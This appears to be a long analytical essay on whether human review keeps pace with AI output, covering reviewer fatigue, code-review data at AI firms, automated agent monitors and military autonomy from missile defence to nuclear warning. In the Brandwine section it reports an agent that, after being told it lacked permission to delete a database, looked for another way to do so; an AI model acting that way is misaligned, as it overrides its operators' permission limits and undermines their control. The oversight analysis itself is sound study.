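| AI's error rate | Errors rejected | Sound outputs rejected | Review pays if an error costs more than |
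|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 100 | 35 | 0.35 times a needless rejection |
| 1 in 10 | 20 | 63 | 3 times |
| 1 in 100 | 2 | 69 | 35 times |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.2 | 70 | 350 times |

If wrongly rejecting the AI's answer is as bad as wrongly accepting it, as in a quiz or a chess game, review stops helping once the AI is wrong less than about 26 per cent of the time. In other work, one mistake is often much worse than the other. Needlessly rejecting a software change may waste an hour, while accepting a harmful change to a bank's payment system could cost millions. Even these poor reviewers would then be worth having if the AI were wrong only once in 1,000 times. This is the main reason results from chess and the pooled experiments don't carry over directly to safety checks, where reviewers can stop an action but don't usually have to supply a better one.

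The estimate assumes that reviewers at work reject errors as often as people solving puzzles in a study. Experts may reject more, and a tired reviewer who has seen nothing wrong for a month may reject fewer. If reviewers reject almost no errors, review is almost never worthwhile.

### Brandwine's case against approval

In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a senior engineer at Amazon Security, argues that companies shouldn't treat human approval as the gold standard of control. He says people who are repeatedly asked to approve agents' actions do a good job at first, then an adequate one, then quickly a poor one. He compares them to an emergency department nurse who responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency.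 Safety specialists call this the normalisation of deviance, in which people take a shortcut, nothing terrible happens, and the shortcut becomes normal practice.

Brandwine also describes a problem that would remain even if reviewers never tired. An agent that was supposed to upgrade a database fixed on deleting it and building a new one. When told it lacked permission, it looked for another way to do the same thing. A reviewer who refuses one request may therefore have to recognise the same plan in a different form. He found that agents behaved much better when somebody explained that the action would disrupt a live system, but to give that explanation, a reviewer has to understand why the request is dangerous.

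Amazon's alternative is to hold the person who deploys an agent responsible for what it does, give each agent its own identity in the company's records, and use automatic rules that block destructive actions and limit each agent's permissions. Brandwine concedes that none of this is foolproof. Amazon objects to high-speed approval rather than all supervision, according to Clubic's *Pourquoi Amazon ne veut plus d'humains pour surveiller certaines IA*, and would keep human approval where it is absolutely necessary, according to Playtech's *Amazon spune că omul nu trebuie să aprobe fiecare pas al AI-ului*. After a series of outages, the company began requiring a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted code changes by less experienced colleagues, as The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* reports.

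Brandwine gives no measurements, and Amazon has a commercial interest in agents that don't have to wait. He says the company is weighing the risk of untried software against the risk of falling behind. His account of attention agrees with Mitchell and colleagues' account of fatigue, but it doesn't show that removing the reviewer is the right response. Companies could instead cut unnecessary review requests, just as a hospital whose nurses ignore alarms could get rid of most of the false ones.

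### Redesigning review

Mitchell and colleagues want to keep human oversight and redesign it around what people can do, partly by asking them for fewer decisions. An organisation can define in advance what an agent may do alone, let programs check whatever doesn't need judgement, and show the reviewer finished work instead of a stream of small requests.

How well this works depends on which decisions reach the reviewer. The team has 40 hours to review 400 items a week, of which perhaps four contain a serious error. Spending six minutes on each item might catch 20 per cent of the errors, or 0.8 a week on average. Spending an hour on each of 40 items might catch 80 per cent of the errors in those items. If the team picks the 40 at random, they will contain 0.4 errors on average, and it will catch about 0.3. If it can pick items that contain three of the four errors, it will catch 2.4 on average.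 Concentrating on 40 items is better only if they contain more than a quarter of the errors, which is more than two and a half times as many as a random selection would contain on average. An AI system could choose the items, but the reviewers would then never see the errors in items it did not select.

Mitchell and colleagues would also have reviewers record their own view before seeing the AI's, so that its answer can't influence theirs. They would bar anyone who benefits from an approval from giving it, and stop rewarding reviewers for volume. Some of these changes are unpopular. Early evidence suggests that people dislike systems that make them rely on AI less.

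The evidence for training is somewhat better. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 analysis. Most of the experiments never told participants whether their decisions were right. In those that did, people and AI together seemed to do somewhat better. Explaining the AI's reasoning was associated with gains when participants also received this feedback, and with losses when they didn't. A plausible reason is that feedback teaches people when to believe an explanation, while an explanation alone mostly makes the answer more persuasive. The comparison is between different experiments, so it doesn't prove that feedback caused the gain. Shaw and Nave's participants continued to follow faulty AI even when they received feedback, so feedback may reduce the problem without removing it.

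Reviewers often get no such feedback in real work, because errors are rare or surface months later. Mitchell and colleagues therefore propose planting known errors among the items to see whether reviewers catch them. Suppose a reviewer checks 100 items a day and one in 1,000 has a real error. The reviewer sees one every ten days, and nobody learns anything from the ones that get through. If the organisation plants five errors a day, it has 25 results after a working week. A reviewer who catches five needs a break or retraining, and one who catches 20 is probably still paying attention. The reviewer has 5 per cent more items to check, but also sees errors often enough to keep looking for them.

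Planted errors can only test for mistakes somebody has already thought of, so a reviewer could find all of them and still miss a new kind of failure. The organisation also has to make sure a planted error never takes effect when the reviewer misses it. Mitchell and colleagues point out that this sort of monitoring is workplace surveillance, and that managers could turn it into a performance score. Reviewers who work for the score might learn to spot the planted errors instead of the real ones.

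Their proposals come from research on automation and attention, and they haven't tested them together on people who supervise AI agents. The proposals also take time, which matters to a firm under competitive pressure. In the ten-hour job, if forming an independent view first made the half-hour check last an hour, the job would take 1 hour 35 minutes at an AI speed-up of 100, instead of 1 hour 5 minutes. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend that reviewers regularly do the work without AI, to keep the skill they need to judge it. A reviewer who does this one day a week has 32 hours left for reviewing instead of 40.

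## What companies do when human review is the slowest step

Software companies already have more AI output than their reviewers can read carefully, and their records show who looked at each change. A programmer usually submits a change as a pull request, a proposal to alter the shared code. A colleague comments on it or approves it, and somebody then merges it into the product. AI agents now write code far faster than anyone can read it, and Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, thinks this process used to work because senior engineers happened to read code faster than junior engineers could write it.

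### How much more there is to read

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. This figure covers production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude. Its leaders have put the share at 90 per cent or more, but they include scripts and experimental code. Anthropic considers the lower figure conservative because its tracing has gaps and other software generated some of the remaining lines. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites similar reports that AI writes at least three-quarters of new code at Google and OpenAI.

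In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024. If engineers spent an hour a day reading each other's changes in 2024, reading all the new code at the same pace would take eight hours.

Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the productivity gain because it measures quantity, not quality. In a March poll of 130 of its research staff, the median respondent thought they produced four times as much with Anthropic's newest model as they would without AI, and Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower. In August, the company wrote that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026).

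The formula for the overall speed-up shows how these figures could all be roughly right. If AI made some steps eight times faster but the whole process is still less than twice as fast, the other steps must have taken more than about 43 per cent of the original time. Those steps include review, but also the time experiments spend waiting for computers.

The most detailed outside measurement comes from a mid-sized business software company. In June 2025, its chief technology officer announced that AI should double engineers' productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses the company's records for 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The company took no part in the analysis.

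Monthly pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. AI probably caused only part of that rise. He et al. compared developers with coworkers in the same months, and their main estimate was that AI had multiplied a developer's output by 1.46. The company's total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5-fold.

### Changes that wait

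Some of the extra work was delayed. He and colleagues compared pull requests the company had labelled AI-written with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. Those labelled AI-written took about 20 per cent longer from the first human review to the end, and about 22 per cent longer in total. The labelled changes may have been harder, so AI might not be the cause. The comparison also misses any delay that affected every pull request equally, and the company's work did take longer overall.

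Still, if every reviewer had kept to the old pace and nothing had gone out unreviewed, each month's output would have taken about two months to review, and the backlog would have grown by roughly a month's reviewing every month. Delays of 20 per cent are far too small for the backlog to have grown that fast.

Faros AI reports much longer delays in its data on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. According to Osmani, the median review took more than five times as long once teams had moved from low to high use of AI. Osmani warns that Faros, which sells products to software teams, has a commercial interest in the subject.

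Anyone can send changes to an open-source project, so its review queue can grow without limit. The programmer Armin Ronacher reports in *The Final Bottleneck* (2026) that the OpenClaw project had more than 2,500 open pull requests in February 2026. While pull requests wait, the shared code keeps changing, so some can no longer be merged without updates, and by then their authors may have lost interest.

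After its outages, Amazon gave senior engineers the final say on junior engineers' AI-assisted code, which made some changes wait longer. This fits the idea that a firm keeps review when it bears the harm itself, because an outage immediately costs Amazon money. The rule also gives the extra reading to senior engineers, the smallest group. If eight junior engineers each produce ten AI-assisted changes a week, and two senior engineers split the reviews at half an hour per change, the reviews take 40 hours, or half of the senior engineers' combined time. If AI doubles the juniors' output, reviews will take all of the seniors' time, and they will be tempted to approve changes without reading them.

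Agents also have to wait for direction. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company's agents needed at least one human intervention in over half of their successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The figure covers the six months to July and leaves out tasks that failed or had uncertain outcomes. An AI system did the classifying. The figure also doesn't show how long the agents waited, since a ten-second correction and an hour's discussion each count as one intervention.

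But the figure does show that people still contributed to most of the longer tasks that succeeded, while supervising a lot of agent work. By mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent effort for every day of human labour, so a researcher who did nothing but supervise would have had about two hours and 35 minutes for each agent day.

### Limiting what comes in

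Of the four responses, holding back production is the hardest to find. Ronacher's example is the open-source project Pi, which automatically closes pull requests from people its maintainers don't already trust. He argues that when work arrives faster than people can deal with it, a system can keep running only if it limits how much work comes in. He calls the alternative "giving in" and imagines machines writing changes, other machines reviewing them, and people rubber-stamping the results in the morning.

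Maintainers of an open-source project can turn away work at little expense because they didn't pay for it. A company that limits its AI output leaves engineers and expensive software underused, and competitors may ship the features it didn't. Pi's rule also filters people rather than code, so a trusted contributor can still send more AI-written changes than the maintainers can read.

Osmani recommends a milder limit. Before anyone reviews a change, its author would have to state its purpose, keep it small and show that they had tested it. This moves some of the checking to the author, who can do it with less effort than someone who doesn't know the code. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the median pull request instead grew from 35 lines to 61. The company had set a target for merged pull requests, which rewarded output regardless of how carefully anyone had read it.

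On 7 August 2026, OpenAI restricted its new Astra model to more secure research environments. In the following week, computing power for Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent in the training work that OpenAI analysed. Computing power for other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the fall. OpenAI concludes that computing power remains valuable under new controls and will naturally go to other uses. A company could therefore slow its riskiest work to a safe pace without slowing down much overall, which is good if the other work is harmless.

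### Thinner and skipped reviews

Most of the extra work at He and colleagues' company shipped with less human attention. They counted a review as substantive if it included a human-written comment, and an approval without one as silent. The table applies their percentages to 100 pull requests at the start and 310 at the end, which assumes that the percentages and the growth in volume are measured from the same starting point.

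| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| Substantive human review | 39 | 65 |
| Silent human approval | 50 | 146 |
| No human review | 11 | 99 |
| Review by an AI system, with or without a person | 19 | 260 |

The number of substantive reviews rose by two-thirds, slightly more than the number of reviewers, and the median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout. Of the 210 additional pull requests, about 26 received a substantive review, 96 were approved without comment, and 88 received no human review.

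A silent approval may follow a careful reading that found nothing wrong, and half of all pull requests already received one at the start. But by the end, the median reviewer gave about twice as many silent approvals, and the changes had become larger. Unless reviewers became much faster readers, they probably spent less time on each line.

Late in the period, the company began sending some changes through AI review and automatic approval, without requiring a person to see them. Nobody seems to have decided at the outset that people should read less. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept pace by routing work around human review, not by reviewing faster.

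He and colleagues found no harm in their measures. The share of pull requests that undid earlier ones fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They read this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't claim that quality held up, because these measures miss outages, slow decay and faults that nobody has found yet. The Faros data look much worse, with incidents per pull request up 242.7 per cent as teams adopted AI. Faros covers many more teams, but it has something to sell, and teams that adopt AI heavily may differ in other ways. The company in He and colleagues' study had unlimited AI budgets and many new projects, so its results may be better than most.

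Open-source projects seem to skip review even more often. According to *On Autopilot?* (2026), 79 per cent of the merged pull requests that people had written with AI received no review or comment from anybody else. Some of these projects may have only one active developer. That can't explain why, in the same study, changes by people with little ownership of the code were merged faster and with less scrutiny than changes by core members. Maintainers would normally have more reason to check newcomers' work.

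### When another AI does the reading

An automated Claude reviewer now checks every proposed code change at Anthropic for bugs and security flaws before it can merge. In a retrospective test, Anthropic found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its claude.ai website. Boris Cherny, who created the company's coding agent, Claude Code, said that a team of Claude reviewers with different roles catches "pretty much every bug" and that a person still gives the final approval (Fortune, 2026).

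Both claims could be true, because the bugs behind past incidents had already got past Anthropic's engineers and were presumably harder to catch than most. The test shows that an AI reviewer adds something to human review. To learn what would happen if it replaced people, Anthropic would also have to count the bugs that people catch and Claude misses.

Osmani reports that Anthropic's review tool raised the share of the company's pull requests that get a substantive review from 16 to 54 per cent. The tool does the extra reviews, so they wouldn't count as substantive under He and colleagues' definition. A company can therefore truthfully report that it reviews more of its code while its employees read less of it.

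Using several AI reviewers helps if they notice different things. Osmani describes an engineer who ran four review tools from different companies on 146 pull requests. Of the 617 places flagged in the code, 93.4 per cent were flagged by only one tool, and none by all four. This supports Ghanem's advice to use systems that fail independently. A company using only one of the tools would have missed most of what the four found, though some of the flags were probably false alarms.

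Some people at the leading AI companies say they hardly read code any more. OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam wrote that he barely looks at raw code, and that his colleagues are losing "the ability and the will" to take ownership of research done by models. Another OpenAI researcher, who writes under the name roon, said that staff have little choice but to ask a second copy of Astra to read what the first one produced, though people were still reading the code about one model generation earlier. Bodkin and colleagues quote both researchers. These are individual accounts, not company policy.

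Kun Chen, a former senior engineer at Meta who now works alone, has gone further. He runs 20 to 30 agents at once, ships about 40 pull requests a day and has largely stopped reviewing them. He writes detailed plans before the agents start, an automatic check examines the code before it merges, and he steps in when an agent gets stuck. He now mostly directs the work instead of reviewing it, much as Drexler recommends for fast work. Osmani thinks the method suits Chen because he has no large team and no old system full of hidden problems, and doubts that it would work for a team with many users.

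### Approving each action

Coding agents can also ask for permission while they work, for example before they run a command. According to The Decoder's report on an Anthropic study, experienced users of Claude Code let it work without manual approval more often than new users do. They also interrupt it more often, in about 9 per cent of work steps compared with 5 per cent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and instead intervene when something goes wrong.

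The same study looked at agents that other companies build on Claude. Some form of human oversight covered 87 per cent of the agents' actions in simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67 per cent in complex ones, such as writing a compiler or finding unknown security flaws. A complex task takes many more actions, so approving every one takes longer. But a mistake in a complex task can do more damage, and Drexler's argument implies that people would watch those tasks more closely. They may be checking the finished product instead.

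Anthropic uses automated systems to check its agents' actions. Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. An automatic monitor checks every action before it takes effect, usually within seconds. That month it blocked over 20,000 of more than a billion decisions, or about one in 47,000. A second system examines the agents' activity afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week. Further automated review narrows these to about 50 that reach a person.

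Pistillo and colleagues also assumed that people could review fifty cases a week in their imagined incident. Agents still have to wait for approval before acting, but for seconds instead of hours, and a person learns of a problem only if the machines pass it on. The low rate of blocking doesn't show how well this works, because it could mean either that the agents rarely misbehave or that the monitor rarely notices when they do.

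Anthropic also publishes an index of how much of its AI research Claude "leads". The share rose from under 1 per cent in February 2026 to 26 per cent in August. The index uses a scale from 0, where AI does nothing, to 5, where it works without human involvement. Claude leads a task at level 4, where it does most of the work from a general request while a person supervises, corrects its course and approves the result. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, where AI does large parts of a task under close direction.

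The company built the index from internal records such as Slack messages, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Such records can show who did a task but are much less likely to show how carefully somebody read the result. All of this research still formally has a person in the loop, but Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can approve work at the "leads" level without understanding it.

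### From written code to released software

If companies dropped human review entirely, they might release much less additional software than the growth in code suggests. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, with records of their AI use, and compared developers who began using AI tools with similar developers. Tools that complete a line of code raised the number of commits, or saved changes, by 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to 140 per cent, and agents that work alone brought it to 180 per cent.

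The gains were much smaller at later stages. MIT Sloan reports that developers started 50 per cent more projects and made 30 per cent more releases. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, puts the increase in releases at 20 per cent, perhaps because it used a different version or measure.

| Stage | Increase with AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code written | 741% |
| Commits | 180% |
| Pull requests | 65% |
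| Releases | 20% or 30% |

Most of the gap between 180 and 30 per cent arises before a colleague sees the work. Developers wrote 8.4 times as many lines but submitted only 1.65 times as many pull requests. Some of the code was probably wordier than a person would have written, and developers must have thrown some of it away. They may also have checked the AI's code themselves before submitting it, a form of human review that no record shows. Others may have submitted less because they knew their colleagues were busy.

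Colleagues' review can account for only part of the last step, from pull requests to releases, which also includes testing and deciding when to release. Even if removing review closed the whole gap between pull requests and releases, releases would rise by a further 27 to 38 per cent. That is far below the gain from removing review in the ten-hour job, though the comparison is rough because one release can contain five changes and another fifty.

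Demirer and colleagues attribute the pattern to human bottlenecks in the chain of production. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort, a measure of how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. An elasticity of zero means a job needs the two in fixed proportions, while above one, output can keep growing with more AI alone. In economists' usual formula, with AI and human effort given equal weight for illustration, unlimited AI effort would raise output by only 26 per cent if human effort stayed the same.

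The estimate reflects how people and companies worked with the tools they had, so it could rise as AI takes over more of the human steps. Faster production might still not matter much to customers, because changing code review doesn't give people more time to use apps. In four large app marketplaces, Demirer and colleagues found a moderate increase in new apps but no increase in total use.

### Which reviews go first

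For ordinary software changes, companies mostly shorten or skip human review. At the company in He and colleagues' study, nearly nine in ten of the extra pull requests got a silent approval or no human review. The company recruited more reviewers, and some changes waited longer, but it didn't limit output to what people could check. This is one company in favourable conditions, but the Faros data show a similar trend, with 31.3 per cent more pull requests merging without any review as teams adopted AI.

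Gwern's argument implies that review should disappear first where AI adds the most speed and mistakes do the least damage. Chen's one-person business fits this well. The newer projects at He and colleagues' company also fit, because AI raised a developer's output there by 44 per cent, compared with a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older projects. Reviewers are therefore probably under the most pressure in new code, which fewer other systems depend on. Amazon's rule also fits, since it brought review back after damaging failures. Research at AI companies fits less well, because developers there use AI heavily and read less, even though a flaw in their work could end up in a model that millions of people use.

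People have kept more control over the direction of work than over its review. OpenAI says that its staff still set research priorities and decide whether to scale up, pause or release a system, and that planning is a minimal share of what its agents produce, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a model writes). But a plan takes far fewer words than the code that carries it out, so the agents' planning could still have a large influence on what people decide.

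Much of this evidence comes from companies describing themselves. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the systems whose usefulness they are measuring, and both are trying to persuade governments that AI is developing quickly. Their claim that AI writes most of their code is believable, because He and colleagues found a similar pattern at a company that sells something else, where AI wrote about 90 per cent of pull requests by the end. The size of the benefit is much less certain. Anthropic's figures range from eight times as much code to research that is less than twice as fast. The lower figure deserves more weight, because research speed is closer to what matters than the amount of code, and the figure does less to advertise the product. OpenAI's admission that its agents often need help is also more credible than its claims about their success, because the admission does less to advertise them.

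Bodkin and colleagues point out that neither company publishes a measure of whether its staff understand the work they approve, and that neither has named a figure at which it would slow down. They propose that independent auditors choose pieces of research and ask the people responsible to explain them without help from AI. If they could not, the company would have to pause any release that depended on the work until somebody understood it.

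The auditors would examine only a random sample of projects. If a quarter of a company's projects would fail an audit, 17 audits would have a 99 per cent chance of finding at least one failure. If one in 20 would fail, the same chance would require 90 audits. Teams would need to spend time understanding their work in case an auditor chose it, so a company that accepted the audits would lose some of the speed it had gained by reading less.

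## What armed forces do when an opponent can act faster

Military rivalry is the hardest test of the human speed limit because the slower side can lose outright. A warship may sink if its crew takes too long to approve a shot at an incoming missile, whereas a firm that keeps its human reviewers after its rivals drop theirs loses customers gradually and can reverse that decision the next year.

A firm's gain from removing people keeps growing as its machines speed up, but a gun crew more often faces a deadline. Waiting for human approval does no harm as long as the approval comes before the last chance to fire, but it is useless once the missile has hit. The pressure to remove people therefore depends heavily on how much time there is to decide.

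John Boyd, a US Air Force colonel, described combat as a loop in which each side observes, orients, decides and acts. He argued that the faster side leaves its opponent responding to a situation that no longer exists. The Pentagon's targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026 without public announcement, applies similar reasoning to AI. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's prediction that fast warfare and rivals' progress "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

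An army that can build drones faster than it can train operators also has a reason to shrink the operator's role, even when no single decision is urgent. If every drone needs its own operator, 10,000 drones need 10,000 operators. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November gives a planned new command until October 2027 to reach its initial capability. The command's mission is to build cheap unmanned systems at scale.

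### Flash war

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who worked on autonomous weapons policy at the Pentagon, fears that two automated forces could start or widen a war before anyone had time to step in. In his 2018 book *Army of None*, he calls this a flash war, after the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when US share prices fell by 5 or 6 per cent within minutes and recovered almost as fast. A five-second automatic halt on a Chicago futures exchange helped end the fall, but Scharre points out that a war has no exchange that could halt both sides.

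The danger comes from how the two sides' machines respond to each other, which neither side can test because each keeps its software secret. Suppose each side's drones fire 1.5 shots for every shot they receive, and a full exchange takes four seconds. Each exchange would multiply the firing by 2.25, so after a minute it would be about 190,000 times as heavy as at the start, if the drones had enough ammunition. Commanders who need ten minutes to find out what is happening would do so long after the fighting had ended.

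If one side's drones fire only 0.6 shots for each one they receive, every exchange multiplies the firing by 0.9, and the firing dies out. A country can therefore stop this kind of escalation by restraining its own machines, even if its opponent doesn't. But its drones take more fire than they return, so commanders may be reluctant to accept the limit.

Nobody has recorded a flash war. Unlike software companies, generals have a reason to avoid one, because losing control of their own forces would be a military disaster and they would bear much of the harm themselves. But they have to guess how the other side's machines will behave, and they may find out only in a crisis.

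### Missile defence: seconds

Missile defence allows the least time. A missile flying at 700 metres a second that a ship first detects 28 kilometres away arrives in 40 seconds. If the ship's interceptor needs 15 seconds, the crew has 25 seconds to decide. If ten missiles come at once, the crew has two and a half seconds for each. Navies and air defence units have therefore used automatic modes for decades, and Scharre counts at least 30 countries with defensive weapons that can fire under human supervision but without human approval.

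During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot, an American system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, destroyed two friendly jets. On 23 March, a battery's computer classified a British Tornado as a missile that homes in on radars, and the battery received no identification signal from the aircraft. Britain's Ministry of Defence found that the crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They fired and killed both airmen on board. Ten days later, another battery tracked a US Navy F/A-18 as a ballistic missile. In Scharre's account, the crew meant only to ready its launchers, but the system was in automatic mode and fired, killing the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

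The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it was defending, and had almost certainly destroyed at least eight. Including the two friendly jets, Patriot engaged 11 targets. The board also explained that even rare errors mattered because coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties past about 60 Patriot units, which produced millions of chances for a mistake. At a rate of one error in 500,000 encounters, a million encounters would lead to two errors.

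The board wanted operators to have more oversight and control, which is reasonable for aircraft because they usually give operators more time than ballistic missiles do. But a rule that lets the machine fire by itself only at missiles fails when the machine mistakes an aircraft for a missile. The Tornado's crew died even though a person was in the loop, because that person had a minute to decide and little information besides the computer's label.

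People can also make the mistake themselves. In July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's computers correctly showed the airliner climbing, but crew members reported that it was descending towards them. Both cases suggest that a short review by frightened people adds much less protection than the phrase "human in the loop" implies, though neither shows that automatic fire is safe.

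### Drones that lose their link

Jamming is another reason, besides speed, to remove a person from control. Most small attack drones in Ukraine need a radio link to a pilot, and both armies jam those links, often in the last few hundred metres before the target. Many drones can now lock on to a target the pilot has chosen and finish the attack by themselves if the link fails.

Kateryna Bondar, in a 2025 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, wrote that this raised the share of drones hitting their targets from 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. An army that went from 15 to 75 per cent would need fewer than one and a half drones per hit on average, instead of nearly seven. The figures rest partly on reports from Ukrainian developers and soldiers, and conditions vary, but even half that gain would matter to a unit short of drones.

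The pilot still chooses the target and loses only the ability to call off the attack. A drone travelling at 100 kilometres an hour covers 500 metres in 18 seconds. If a civilian walks up to the target vehicle in that time, a pilot whose signal is jammed can't abort. An older drone jammed at the same point would probably have gone out of control and missed.

A drone that looks for a new target after losing its link would remove much more. In 2021, a panel of UN experts reported that forces in Libya had used drones, including the Turkish Kargu-2, programmed to attack without a data connection to an operator. The panel didn't say whether these drones had killed anyone on their own, and the Kargu-2's maker has said an operator has to confirm a strike.

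Armies have also found a way to keep human pilots in control despite jamming. Russia and Ukraine both fly drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming can't cut off. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but the pilot sees the target until impact. Jamming therefore encourages armies to use autonomous drones but doesn't force them to, and their choice depends on which solution is cheaper and works better.

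### Target lists: reviews without a deadline

AI can also produce targets much faster than people can examine them. In April 2024, the Israeli-Palestinian outlet +972 Magazine, with the Hebrew site Local Call, published interviews with six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers about Lavender, a system that rated people in Gaza by how likely they were to be militants. The officers said that early in the war it marked as many as 37,000 people. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly checking that the person was a man. The officers also said the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10 per cent of cases.

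The Israeli army disputes this. It said that it doesn't use AI to identify militants or predict who is one, that Lavender is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts examine each target independently. Outsiders can't settle the matter, because the army hasn't published records of the reviews. The officers' accounts are consistent, but they cover only particular units and weeks. Not everyone on the list became the target of a strike.

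If the accounts are right, a shortage of reviewers can't fully explain the haste. Twenty seconds each for 37,000 people comes to about 206 hours of work. An hour each would have taken 100 officers a little over nine weeks. That is a long time in a war, but according to the same officers, many of these people were at home with their families when the strikes came, so there was often no incoming missile that required a quick decision. Commanders set the pace because they wanted more targets. Reviews got shorter for much the same reason they do at a company with a quota for merged code, except that the people harmed here had no way to complain.

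The United States has used AI in a similar role. IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing the Washington Post, reports that Anthropic's chatbot helped to identify nearly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran. One officer checking all of them in that time would have had about 86 seconds per target. Fifty officers each working one 12-hour shift would have had about 36 minutes per target. Outsiders cannot tell whether the review was cursory without knowing how many people checked the targets and how many of the targets planners had already studied.

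According to NDTV, the Pentagon says that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. In its new doctrine, the Pentagon describes this as current practice but expects people to move from in the loop to on the loop, monitoring actions that AI starts. A tired or overloaded reviewer would then let strikes go ahead by doing nothing. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines but doesn't supply them.

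### Nuclear warning: minutes

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the Soviet bunker that monitored early-warning satellites when the system reported an American missile launch, and then four more. Petrov told his superiors it was a false alarm, though he couldn't be sure. He reasoned that a real attack would involve far more than five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and ground radar had detected no missiles. The satellites had mistaken sunlight on high clouds for rocket engines.

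A pause is valuable here because real attacks are much rarer than false alarms. Suppose a warning system produces a false alarm every two years and a real attack comes once in 1,000 years. Then about 500 of every 501 alarms are false, however convincing each one looks. A machine that responds to the alarm alone will nearly always be wrong, unless its designers have accounted for how rare attacks are and it can't mistake a fault for confirmation. Petrov used knowledge of American strategy that wasn't in the satellite data.

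Petrov's story can mislead, though, because he couldn't launch anything. Other officers and the Soviet leadership would have had to act on his report, and they might have waited for the radar too. Not every officer would have done the same. He had gone against his instructions, and he later put the odds that the alarm was real at about even.

Nuclear powers have kept people in the decision to launch, although the time is short. A missile launched from another continent takes about half an hour to arrive, and by the time officers have confirmed a warning, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide. Leaders can wait mainly because a country with missile submarines at sea can still retaliate after an attack, which makes it less risky to take time to make sure the warning is real.

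The Soviet Union automated part of its system for nuclear retaliation, which was supposed to give its leaders more time to decide whether to launch. According to David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand* (2009), Soviet planners considered and rejected a fully automatic system that would retaliate if an attack killed the leadership. Instead they built Perimeter, in which a few officers in a deep bunker would make the last decision. Some of those involved argued that Perimeter made war less likely, because a leader who knew that retaliation was certain had less reason to launch on a doubtful warning.

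In Lima on 16 November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement does not define control or provide for inspections. American law goes a little further. The defence act for 2025 makes it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle of requiring positive human action to carry out a president's nuclear decision. In late 2025, the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command systems without the support of the United States or Russia.

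These commitments cover the decision itself. They don't stop an AI system from analysing the satellite data, estimating the chance that an attack is real and presenting the president with three options. If Petrov's successor sees only a 97 per cent probability on a screen, a person will still decide, but with much less of the independent knowledge that made Petrov's decision good.

### Where tactics and strategy blur

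Drexler's distinction between tactical and strategic decisions fits missile defence best. A commander decides beforehand when a battery may fire automatically, and the battery then handles each engagement. Even there, as the Patriot losses show, the commander's decision can lead to mistaken firings if the machine misidentifies a target.

The distinction between slow strategic decisions and fast tactical ones fits nuclear warning badly. Whether to launch is the most strategic decision a state can make, yet leaders have as little time to make it as a tactical one. They kept the decision in human hands by spending heavily on submarines and other forces that could survive an attack, which let them wait before responding.

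A flash war also undermines the distinction between tactical and strategic decisions, because thousands of tactical choices could add up to a war that no leader chose. Leaving the strategic decision to people doesn't protect against this if the machines' actions have made it irrelevant by the time the leaders meet. A limit on what each machine can do, such as the 0.6 shots in the example, is better protection.

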